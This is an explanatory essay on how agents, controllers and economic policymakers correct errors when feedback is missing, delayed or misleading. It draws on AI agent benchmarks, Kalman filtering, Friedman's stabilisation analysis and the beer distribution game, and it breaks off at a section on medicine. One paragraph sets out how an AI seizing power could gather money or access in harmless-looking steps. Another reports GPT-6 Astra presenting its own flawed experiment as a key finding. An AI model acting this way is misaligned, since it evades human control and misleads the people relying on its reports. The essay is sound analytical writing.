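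Dokme and colleagues gave every model the same errors. In the customer-service tasks, only GPT-6.1-sol used partial information. It corrected more errors when told that an error had occurred, and more still when told where it was. It also told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%.

With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 16 errors and fully recovered in 13 of those cases. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten but left the customer's request unfinished in all ten cases. Size alone doesn't explain such differences, because Gemma-4-31B fully recovered more often than several larger models. Most of the 12 models tested were small or fairly old, so the experiment can't show whether other leading models recover as well as GPT-6.1-sol.

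In about a quarter of their customer-service runs, two weaker models, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, never corrected the error and made further changes to whatever it had affected, such as buying data for the same phone line. GPT-6.1-sol never did this. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether the further changes were also errors.

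## Missing feedback and steps that cannot be undone

Even an agent that repairs every error it notices can fail if no observation reveals an error, or if the observation comes too late for a repair. For example, a ship's crew in fog with a dead receiver cannot tell that it is off course, and a crew that discovers a reef by hitting it can no longer steer away.

### How many observations an agent can afford to miss

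In the earlier drift model, an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor $a$ at each step. An error in estimating the system's state grows at the same rate. If infections double every week, a health agency that underestimates them by 1,000 this week will underestimate them by 2,000 next week, unless new test results arrive.

In 2004 Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues worked out how many observations an agent can lose before its estimates become useless. They studied the Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts a system's next state from a model and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In their setting, each measurement arrives with probability $p$, independently of the others, as when a radio link drops some messages. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) recount in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the filter is still the best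 estimator under these conditions, but that its expected error grows without limit when $p$ is below a critical value.

A simplified case shows where the critical value comes from. Suppose that any measurement that arrives is exact, so it removes the whole error, and that each step then adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the measurement fails to arrive, the old error grows by a factor $a$, and its square by $a^2$. The average squared error $M$ therefore follows

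$$M_{t+1} = (1-p)\,a^2 M_t + \sigma^2.$$

It stays bounded only if $(1-p)a^2$ is below 1, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

The threshold is 17% for $a=1.1$ and 75% for $a=2$, so the health agency would need test results in more than three weeks out of four. The table gives the typical error after it settles, in multiples of $\sigma$.

| Chance that a measurement arrives | $a=1.1$ | $a=2$ |
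|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | no limit |
| 20% | 5.6 | no limit |
| 15% | no limit | no limit |

The same threshold holds for a single quantity when the measurements are noisy. For systems with many interacting quantities, Sinopoli's team could give only upper and lower bounds on the threshold in general. Mo and Sinopoli later calculated its exact value for most of these systems.

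An agent below the threshold can still know its situation well most of the time and be disastrously wrong only occasionally. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical value depends on how the error is measured. The average size of the error, as opposed to its square, stays bounded whenever $p$ is above $1-1/a$, which is only 9% for $a=1.1$ and 50% for $a=2$. The difference comes from rare, long gaps between measurements. With $a=2$ and a 60% chance of a measurement at each step, a given run of ten steps has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of containing no measurements, but such a gap multiplies an error by 1,024.

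Regular observations are safer than random ones for this reason. At $a=2$, an exact measurement every fourth step keeps the typical error at or below about $9.2\sigma$. If each step instead has a one-in-four chance of a measurement, the average squared error grows without limit.

### Simulation as a substitute for observation

When a measurement is missing, a Kalman filter uses its prediction as the estimate and continues predicting from there. This is a simple internal simulation, with a model of the world replacing observation. Sailors did the same by dead reckoning, calculating a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and heading, and the time elapsed.

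Simulation works very well when the model is exact. A chess program can simulate many moves ahead because it is programmed with the complete rules, and the plan-checking program in the GAVEL experiment also had an exact model.

If the model is slightly wrong, its errors compound too, since each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose a company's number of customers grows by 10% a month and its model assumes 12%. After ten months without sales figures, the model's estimate is about 20% too high. After 50 months, it is about two and a half times the true number. A learned model can also suffer from covariate shift, because it was trained on real situations but has to make predictions from simulated ones.

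Simulating more carefully doesn't expose a mistake in the model. If the crew with the faulty compass navigates by dead reckoning, it will calculate that the ship is exactly on course for all 1,000 km, but the ship will miss the port by 35 km.

Comparing many plans in a simulation also tends to make the chosen plan look better than it is. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. On average, the agent will overestimate the value of the plan that looks best by about $2.5s$. With ten plans, it would overestimate by about $1.5s$. Comparing more plans therefore makes the agent more confident in its choice without making the choice any better. Searching can still help if the plans differ by much more than the simulation's errors.

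### Judging work before the results arrive

Researchers often have to act without quick feedback. After they choose a project, it may take months to get results that show whether they chose well. Until then they depend on judgment, which works rather like an internal simulation of how the project will go.

AI agents' time horizons have grown quickly on tasks that a program can score, but their progress on this kind of judgment has been slower. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents at AI companies that could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as searching for security flaws or making a program run faster. They were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of an adversary.

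In METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but there were signs of progress. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR rates the designs of some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can presumably pass that bar without being one METR would want to use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish because each result depends on people's opinions.

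The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. An employee who handed in the same work would have had to revise it or start again. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

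One of the October failures shows how an agent can misread feedback. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A missing answer could have meant either a weak model or a badly designed experiment, and the agent had to work out which without an error message.

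Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference has little reason to revise its work unless someone else rejects it. However, the scores cover only work that models have not yet mastered. Epoch removed a basic charting task before the October round, for example, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

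### Two tests of research judgment with opposite results

According to *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the ability to judge a research idea before spending time and computing power on it is a bottleneck that benchmarks rarely test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers held strong opinions, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair.

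Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is not far from chance, since guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader who commented on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the model used few tokens and had no web search. More time might have changed both the researchers' and the model's opinions.

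Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a model that did better than experts at a related skill, choosing experiments. Each of their eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test works as follows:

1. It describes an experiment in words.
2. A second AI agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code and runs the experiment on a single high-end chip.
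3. The model reads the results, which include a score if the experiment produced a solution.
4. It decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. They compared how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

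The two tests are compatible because TasteVal returned results throughout. Opus 5.5 could watch each experiment's measurements during the run, cancel the experiment if it looked hopeless, and use the score to choose the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to verify, and they warn that this may overstate how far AI can automate research judgment. They also chose the problems themselves, so the model never had to decide which problem was worth 40 hours of computing.

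This is good evidence for one part of the argument for replanning, that a model can guide a series of experiments better than an expert can when the task returns informative results. It is weaker evidence that missing feedback explains the poor results on TASTE, because the tests also differed in their models, problems and standards of success. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same research problems and vary only how soon it saw the results.

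### How final errors limit success

No later action can repair an irreversible error, however soon the agent notices it. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and a tenth of those errors are irreversible. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of ending the task in failure. Even if the agent instantly repairs every other error, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is at most $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

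More generally, if an agent makes errors at rate $e$ and a share $\phi$ of them are final, its chance of completing $n$ steps is at most

$$(1-e\phi)^n.$$

The table gives this limit for an error rate of 1%.

| Share of errors that are final | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

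LeCun's formula applies again, with $e\phi$ as the error rate, because correcting errors afterward removes all of them except those that cannot be undone, and those still compound.

An agent can raise the limit by checking steps before taking them. If it caught 90% of irreversible errors this way, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%. If it caught 61%, the rate at which the final check in the earlier retail test rejected wrong results, the chance would be about 68%. If only a few steps are dangerous, the agent can check each of them much more thoroughly, but it has to know which ones they are.

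In ordinary work, it can be hard to see that a step cannot be undone. In one software task, an agent has to recover colleagues' lost work from a project's saved history and delete leaked passwords from the same history. The lost work survives only in old versions that no longer belong to any branch, and deleting the passwords for good means discarding old versions. The agent has to recover the work first, because deleting the passwords first would permanently destroy it, even though the agent would be correctly carrying out a legitimate instruction.

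### Restoring an earlier state

The password task comes from *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to make more errors reversible. Each time the agent makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's working files and context. The context is the record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads. If the agent decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

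In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed in all 26 of its new attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the cataloguing program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

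Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed to meet. A run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
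| AgentRewind without notes on failed attempts | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding the context without rewinding the files was worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent no longer remembered changes that were still in the files. Clearing the record of past errors may also counter self-conditioning, but it helped only when the agent kept a short note of what had failed.

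Restarting with notes from earlier attempts also gave the agent many tries but did less well than AgentRewind, so extra tries alone don't explain the gain. The advantage was largest on the longer tasks and smaller on an existing set of terminal tasks, where AgentRewind completed 83.1% and an agent that carried on completed 78.7%. AgentRewind still could not recover from many errors. Of 50 runs that had already got stuck, it rescued 30%, compared with 8% for an agent that carried on.

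AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo messages to other computers or calls to outside services, so it could recover a deleted spreadsheet but couldn't unsend an email or reverse a bank transfer. It also relies on outside checks to show that the agent is stuck. The tasks supplied such a check after every submission, but a company that has chosen the wrong market may have no similar check.

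People similarly make their own plans more reversible by buying a refundable ticket or renting an office before they build one. This lowers $\mu$, the cost of a single wrong action in the bound for DAgger. Reversible options usually cost more, though, and some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be made reversible.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AI safety faces an extreme case of this problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

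1. Above some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, and people could not stop it.
2. Below that level, people survive their failures and can learn from them.
3. A method that keeps weaker systems safe may fail on a system above that level, because the system will have new abilities and face new options.
4. The first attempt to run a system above that level therefore has to succeed, because after a failure nobody would be left to try again.

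Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". Engineers have solved many hard problems by building things that failed and then correcting them. He argues that this method stops working when it matters most, but he does not claim that the problem is impossible to solve in principle.

The usual reply is that smaller trials can come before the critical one, as NASA's Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 flights came before the first Moon landing. In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the critical try has to succeed but argued that people can learn a fair amount beforehand. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems, give a new system limited powers, and increase its abilities in small steps.

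Both sides can accept that trials help, but how much they help depends on which flaws they can reveal. If each small trial has an independent 30% chance of exposing a design's fatal flaw, ten trials would miss it only about 3% of the time. But if one fatal flaw in ten appears only above the dangerous level, at least 10% of fatally flawed designs will pass, however many trials there are. Yudkowsky expects many flaws that appear only above that level, partly because a system might behave well while it is weak if it can't yet achieve its goals any other way.

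Christiano's reply is stronger if a system's abilities grow in small steps rather than sudden jumps, because the last safe trial is then more like the critical one and people can learn more from it about the system that follows. But small steps help only if developers look at the results and stop to fix the problems they find, and a developer racing competitors may do neither.

An AI system that tried to seize power and failed could not count on correcting its mistakes and trying again, because people who discovered the attempt would probably shut it down or watch it much more closely. Closed-loop replanning would help it with the preparations, such as gathering money or access in steps that each look harmless. For the decisive move, it would have to rely on rehearsal and simulation, and its model of how people would respond could be wrong.

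## Delayed feedback in control and economic policy

Correcting an error using old observations can be worse than leaving it alone. For example, a person who finds the shower too cold turns the tap, feels no change and turns it again, and soon the water is scalding. The person senses the temperature accurately, but the water reaching their skin left the tap some time ago.

Suppose water takes 20 seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. Every 10 seconds, the person showering adjusts the tap's temperature setting by the number of degrees the water feels too hot or too cold. The table shows the tap's setting over time, starting at 4 degrees too cold.

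| Time (seconds) | Water feels | Turn of the tap | New tap setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 too cold | 4 up | right |
| 10 | 4 too cold | 4 up | 4 too hot |
| 20 | 4 too cold | 4 up | 8 too hot |
| 30 | right | none | 8 too hot |
| 40 | 4 too hot | 4 down | 4 too hot |
| 50 | 8 too hot | 8 down | 4 too cold |
| 60 | 8 too hot | 8 down | 12 too cold |
| 70 | 4 too hot | 4 down | 16 too cold |

The first turn was enough to fix the temperature, and the next two repeated the correction before the corrected water had arrived. If the tap had no stops, its setting would be 28 degrees too hot after 110 seconds, whereas without any adjustment the water would still be only 4 degrees too cold. Someone who corrected 30% of the error they felt each time would overshoot by about 1 degree and then settle at the right temperature.

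### How delay limits the strength of correction

Adding a delay of $\tau$ steps to the earlier drift model, and leaving out the noise, gives

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-\tau}.$$

The deviation dies away only if

$$0 < k < 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2\tau+1}\right).$$

At the upper limit, the deviation oscillates without growing or shrinking, so we can find the limit by substituting a steady wave, $e_t = \cos(\omega t)$. The change from one step to the next, $-2\sin(\omega/2)\sin(\omega t + \omega/2)$, must then equal the correction, $-k\cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$. The two are in phase when $\omega = \pi/(2\tau+1)$, which gives a period of $4\tau+2$ steps. Their amplitudes are equal when $k = 2\sin(\omega/2)$, which is the limit above in another form.

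| Delay in steps, $\tau$ | Upper limit on $k$ | Largest $k$ without overshoot | Steps per swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 42 |

The person in the shower had a strength of 1, well above the limit of 0.62 for their delay of two steps. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

Checking more often hardly helps if the delay stays the same. A person who adjusted the tap every second would face a delay of 20 steps and a limit of 0.077 per step. Over ten seconds that adds up to 0.77, which is not much more than the 0.62 allowed with one adjustment every ten seconds.

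### When deviations grow by themselves

A shower left alone doesn't get any colder, but some deviations grow until somebody corrects them. If the deviation grows by a factor $a$ at each step, the model becomes

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t - k\,e_{t-\tau}.$$

The correction now has to be strong enough to outpace the growth, which requires $k$ to be above $a-1$, and weak enough not to cause growing swings. As the delay lengthens, the gap between these two limits closes. It disappears when $a = 1 + 1/\tau$, so this kind of correction can work only if

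$$\tau < \frac{1}{a-1}.$$

If a deviation grows by 10% per step, correcting a fixed share $k$ of its last observed value works for $k$ between 0.1 and 1 when the delay is one step, but only between 0.1 and about 0.24 when the delay is five steps. No value of $k$ works when the delay is ten steps. In general, this kind of correction fails if the deviation would multiply by more than about 2.7 during the delay, and the limit is lower for short delays.

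Premise 4 of the argument for replanning is therefore too weak. It requires only that results arrive while the agent can still act on them. But the person in the shower could always act, and acting made matters worse. The agent also has to allow for how much has changed since the observation, including its own changes.

### Friedman's test for a stabilising policy

Governments face the same problem when they try to smooth out booms and recessions. The economist Milton Friedman worked out when such a policy helps in an essay published in 1953 and reprinted in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1966). Let $x$ be the fluctuation in national income that would occur without the policy, with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Let $p$ be what the policy adds to income at the same moment, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two.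 Income then fluctuates with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+p) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_p^2 + 2r\sigma_x\sigma_p.$$

This is smaller than $\sigma_x^2$ only if

$$r < -\frac{\sigma_p}{2\sigma_x}.$$

A policy whose effects are as large as the fluctuations it is meant to offset reduces the variance only if its correlation with them is below −0.5. At a correlation of zero, when it pushes the right way as often as the wrong way, it doubles the variance. The best size is $\sigma_p = -r\sigma_x$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_x$ are the standard deviations of the policy's effects and the original fluctuations. This lowers the variance to $(1-r^2)\sigma_x^2$. With a correlation of −0.5, the government should therefore offset half as much as it would with perfect timing, which removes only a quarter of the variance.

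The result follows from the definition of variance, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how the economy works. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* suggests that this analysis was Friedman's most important contribution to the study of stabilisation policy, although economists have paid it relatively little attention since 1976.

Delay matters because it weakens the correlation between policy and income. Suppose income rises and falls in a regular wave that lasts $P$ months, and the policy is an exact mirror image that arrives $d$ months late. The correlation is then $-\cos(2\pi d/P)$. In a five-year cycle, a full-sized policy has to arrive within ten months to help. A smaller policy can arrive later and still help, but after 15 months a policy of any size makes the fluctuations worse. Real business cycles are much less regular, which makes good timing even harder.

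### How long economic policy takes

Economists divide the delay into three parts. The recognition lag lasts until officials see that something has changed, the decision lag until they act, and the effect lag until their action changes prices or employment. Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, call the first two together the inside lag and the third the outside lag. Interest rates have a short decision lag because a central bank can change them at its next meeting, whereas a tax cut has to pass a legislature. In the 1960s, American supporters of active policy proposed shortening that process by giving the president standby power to make temporary tax changes, but they could not win approval.

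Friedman argued that the lags were long and variable. One piece of evidence came from his work with Anna Schwartz on 18 business cycles since 1870, in which growth in the money supply peaked on average 16 months before business did. But part of that gap is arithmetic, because in any smooth wave the growth rate peaks a quarter of a cycle before the level does, which is a year in a four-year cycle.

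*Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havránek and Rusnák, 2012) combined 198 estimates from 67 studies covering 30 countries. Each study estimated how prices respond over time to an unexpected rise in interest rates, and Havránek and Rusnák recorded how long prices took to fall the furthest. After they adjusted for weaknesses in some of the studies, the average lag was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19 months. The unadjusted averages were 42 months for the United States, 27 for Italy and 15 for the Czech Republic. Lags tended to be longer in countries with more developed financial systems, perhaps because banks there can protect themselves in more ways against unexpected rate changes.

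The 29-month figure is less precise than it looks. In 98 of the 198 estimates, prices were still falling when the study's forecast period ended, so the recorded lag depended on when the forecast stopped, usually after five years. The other 100 estimates had an average lag of 18 months. The figure also measures the time until the price level reaches its lowest point. The policy has stopped reducing inflation by then, so its effect on inflation must peak earlier.

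The inflation of 2021 to 2023 shows how hard it is to measure these lags in a single episode. By mid-2021, American consumer prices were rising by more than 5% a year. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected the surge to fade and kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. It then raised the rate above 5% within 14 months. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, three months after the first increase, and had fallen to 3% a year later. Interest rates may have worked unusually quickly, since banks and bond markets began to raise borrowing costs before the Federal Reserve acted. But energy prices fell and supply chains recovered in the same period, which would have lowered inflation anyway. The recognition lag is easier to see, because officials took most of a year to decide that the inflation was not temporary.

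### Phillips's models and the case for fixed rules

The economist A. W. Phillips, now known mainly for the Phillips curve that relates unemployment to wage growth, had trained as an engineer and treated economic policy as a problem in control. In models published in 1954, he compared three ways for a government to respond to a fall in demand:

- Proportional policy responds to the current shortfall in output. It closes only part of a lasting gap, because the policy weakens as the gap shrinks.
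- Integral policy responds to the total shortfall so far. It eventually closes the gap, but it tends to make output swing above and below the target, because the accumulated total keeps the policy going after output has recovered.
- Derivative policy responds to how fast output is changing. It eases off as output recovers, which damps the swings.

Phillips found that a combination of the three could work well. In work published in 1957, he showed that the right combination depended heavily on the length of the lags and on how a policy's effect was spread over time. A combination that steadied the economy under one pattern of lags could destabilize it under another.

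Friedman doubted that anyone knew the lags well enough to choose such a mixture. He proposed that the central bank instead increase the money supply at a constant, published rate, whatever the economy was doing. This is open-loop execution, chosen because feedback arrives too late to use safely. Friedman didn't expect it to end business cycles, only to remove the disturbances that policy was adding.

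Bordo and Schwartz favour such a rule but report mixed evidence from simulations of its performance. Friedman found that it would have done better than actual policy between the world wars. Most studies of the years from 1945 to the mid-1960s found that officials' judgment did better than a rule of 3% or 4% growth. A later study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s again favoured the rule. All these comparisons depend on the assumption that people would have behaved much the same under a different policy.

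Central banks have since settled on closed-loop policy, but they base it on forecasts. Havránek and Rusnák note that most central banks with an inflation target set policy for the inflation they expect in 12 to 24 months. This reduces the harm caused by the delay before policy takes effect, if the forecasts are good enough.

### The beer distribution game

Business schools have used the beer distribution game since the 1960s to show how people handle delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1, and the team tries to keep its total cost low. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and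 the players may not talk to one another.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a draft of a 1989 article, analysed 11 supply-chain games played by students and executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on. That single change caused large swings. The factory's weekly orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases in about week 20. The largest backlog averaged 35 cases, and stock then peaked at an average of 40. Orders tend to vary more at each step up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

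On average, the teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. This average probably understates the players' costs slightly, because Sterman discarded most of the 48 games he collected due to bookkeeping errors, which were a little more common in the games with the highest costs.

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

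$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta L).$$

Here $S$ is the stock in hand, less any backlog, and $L$ is the beer already ordered but not yet delivered. $S'$ is the target, $\alpha$ is the share of the shortfall that the player orders each week, and $\beta$ is the share of undelivered beer that the player takes into account. This rule explained about 71% of the variation in the average player's orders. The best settings were $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, which means ordering the whole shortfall at once but counting everything already on its way. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the undelivered beer.

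Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. One factory manager with $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=0.65$ placed three weeks of orders before receiving any of the beer. The shower has the same two-step delay, since the person turned the tap three times before feeling the first turn. The manager's $\alpha$ was just above the limit of 0.62. The manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager, with $\beta$ close to 1 and $\alpha=0.35$, faced even larger swings in the distributor's orders but placed orders that varied less than those the distributor sent.

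The players didn't see that they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw the pattern of customer demand, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and many said they needed better forecasts. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not have stopped a player who ignored undelivered beer from ordering too much. Blaming the customers also makes it harder for players to learn from experience, because it gives them no reason to change how they order.

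The bullwhip effect persisted when Croson and Donohue told every player the range of possible demand in a 2006 study, so reasonable caution about unknown demand can't be the only cause. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts that they also found smaller swings, but still some, when players could see one another's stock. Other experiments with delayed and indirect effects have mostly agreed with Sterman's, and people have often done worse than simple rules.

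### Language models in the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Their best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, and incurred costs up to 80% lower than the student teams' over 30 repetitions. Sterman's players spent ten times as much as the benchmark, a good simple rule. If the students did about as badly, the best models would still have spent about twice as much as the benchmark.

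The comparison favours the models in some ways. The 80% figure comes from the best of many set-ups, which used carefully tuned prompts, limits on the models' orders and a central program that shared information between the four firms. The classic game does not allow firms to share information.

The choice of model had the largest effect on costs. Without shared information, many older models ran up costs about ten times as high as those of the human teams. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and Qwen-3 4B's costs were less than half of GPT-5 mini's. Long and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning. The results fit that explanation, since the small Qwen model did better than larger ones, but the models also differed in other ways.

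Even models with low average costs sometimes placed wild orders. When Long and colleagues repeated the game with the same customer demand, the models' orders varied between runs. The variation grew at each step up the chain. It also grew over time, as early differences changed the stocks and backlogs that later decisions depended on. Combining several answers from a model didn't remove this instability, which suggests that it came from how the models decided what to order, and not just from the randomness of individual answers.

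Two remedies made the models more reliable. One was a fixed budget, which stopped a model that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. The other was reinforcement learning on simulated games, with a reward based on the costs of the whole chain. Reinforcement learning worked better than limits on orders, but it requires access to the model and a measure of total cost. That measure may be hard to get in a real supply chain, where separate companies may not share their costs.

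### Correcting with old information

The simplest way to handle a delay is to correct more gently. This requires only a rough estimate of the delay's length, and an agent that is unsure can choose a correction strength that is safe for the longest likely delay. However, gentle correction is slow to counter large shocks, and it may be too weak to stop deviations that grow by themselves.

An agent can respond faster if it keeps track of what it has already done. Let $u_t$ be the agent's adjustment at step $t$. In a system that stays where it is put, like the shower, the best estimate of the current deviation is the last observed one plus every adjustment made since:

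$$\hat{e}_t = e_{t-\tau} + u_{t-1} + \dots + u_{t-\tau}.$$

After turning the tap up by 4 degrees, the person in the shower would still feel water that was 4 degrees too cold, but would wait because the estimate was now zero. Similarly, an AI agent that has started a long computation needs a record that the job is running, or it may start the job again when it sees no result.

Suppose random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ also disturbs the system at every step. An agent that corrects the whole estimated deviation keeps the deviation's variance at $(\tau+1)\sigma^2$. No method can do better, because the agent hasn't yet seen the latest disturbances. With a delay of one step, this is $2\sigma^2$, compared with $2.39\sigma^2$ for an agent that ignores its past actions but chooses the best value of $k$. Gentle correction therefore adds little variance when disturbances are small and frequent.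 Keeping track of past actions helps more with a big deviation, because the agent can correct it all at once.

Keeping track of pending orders is harder when many agents act on the same system. Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders, but in a market each firm sees only its own plans. If ten developers notice a shortage of offices and each starts a building large enough to end it, the city will have far too many offices a few years later. Sterman notes that commercial construction and other markets where delays are long and firms know little about their competitors' plans are among the least stable.

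When the effects of an action take time to develop, the agent needs a model of the system as well as a record of its actions. The engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller of this kind in 1957, now called the Smith predictor:

1. The controller sends each action to the real system and to a model of it.
2. It uses a version of the model without the delay to estimate what its actions will achieve, and it responds to that estimate immediately.
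3. It uses a second version, with the delay, to predict what the measurement should be now.
4. It compares this prediction with the real measurement and adds the difference to its estimate, so that it also corrects outside disturbances and mistakes in the model.

If the model is exact, the delay no longer limits how strongly the controller can correct. But a small mistake about the delay can bring the swings back. If the shower water takes 30 seconds to arrive and the person counts only the last 20 seconds of adjustments, correcting the whole estimated error produces growing swings, while correcting half of it would still work. An agent with an uncertain model should therefore combine prediction with gentler correction.

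Smith's original design also fails if deviations grow by themselves, because any mismatch between the system and the model grows too. Other predictors avoid this by starting each prediction from the latest measurement, and with a good model they can work with delays longer than the limit of $1/(a-1)$ steps. But they can't correct a disturbance until it has been measured, and it keeps growing during the delay. With growth of 10% per step, the typical deviation is at least $5.8\sigma$ for a delay of ten steps and $42\sigma$ for a delay of 30.

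One way to avoid these difficulties is to shorten the delay by making the decision closer to the event. A thermostatic valve mixes hot and cold water next to a sensor, so it can respond before the water reaches the pipe. Similarly, government spending on unemployment benefits rises as soon as people lose their jobs and claim, without anyone having to recognise a recession or pass a law. Friedman preferred automatic responses over officials' discretion partly for this reason. In a passage quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), he argued that inertia and politics delay official action and make officials slow to reverse a policy that turns out to be wrong.

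An automatic response has to be designed in advance, so it suits problems that people can foresee and measure. It also needs to respond to the right information. All the players in the beer game decided immediately, but three of the four were responding to another player's orders instead of to customers. A factory that received the shop's sales figures every week would have seen steady sales of eight cases and had much less reason to brew 32.

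## Misleading feedback and surrogate endpoints in medicine

An agent can get prompt feedback, respond to it correctly and still move away from its goal if the feedback is misleading. Premise 3 of the argument for replanning assumes that the feedback is a reliable guide to the goal. Medicine is a good place to test this assumption because doctors often judge treatments by early measurements, and randomised trials have sometimes shown later whether patients did better.

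### Why trials use early measurements

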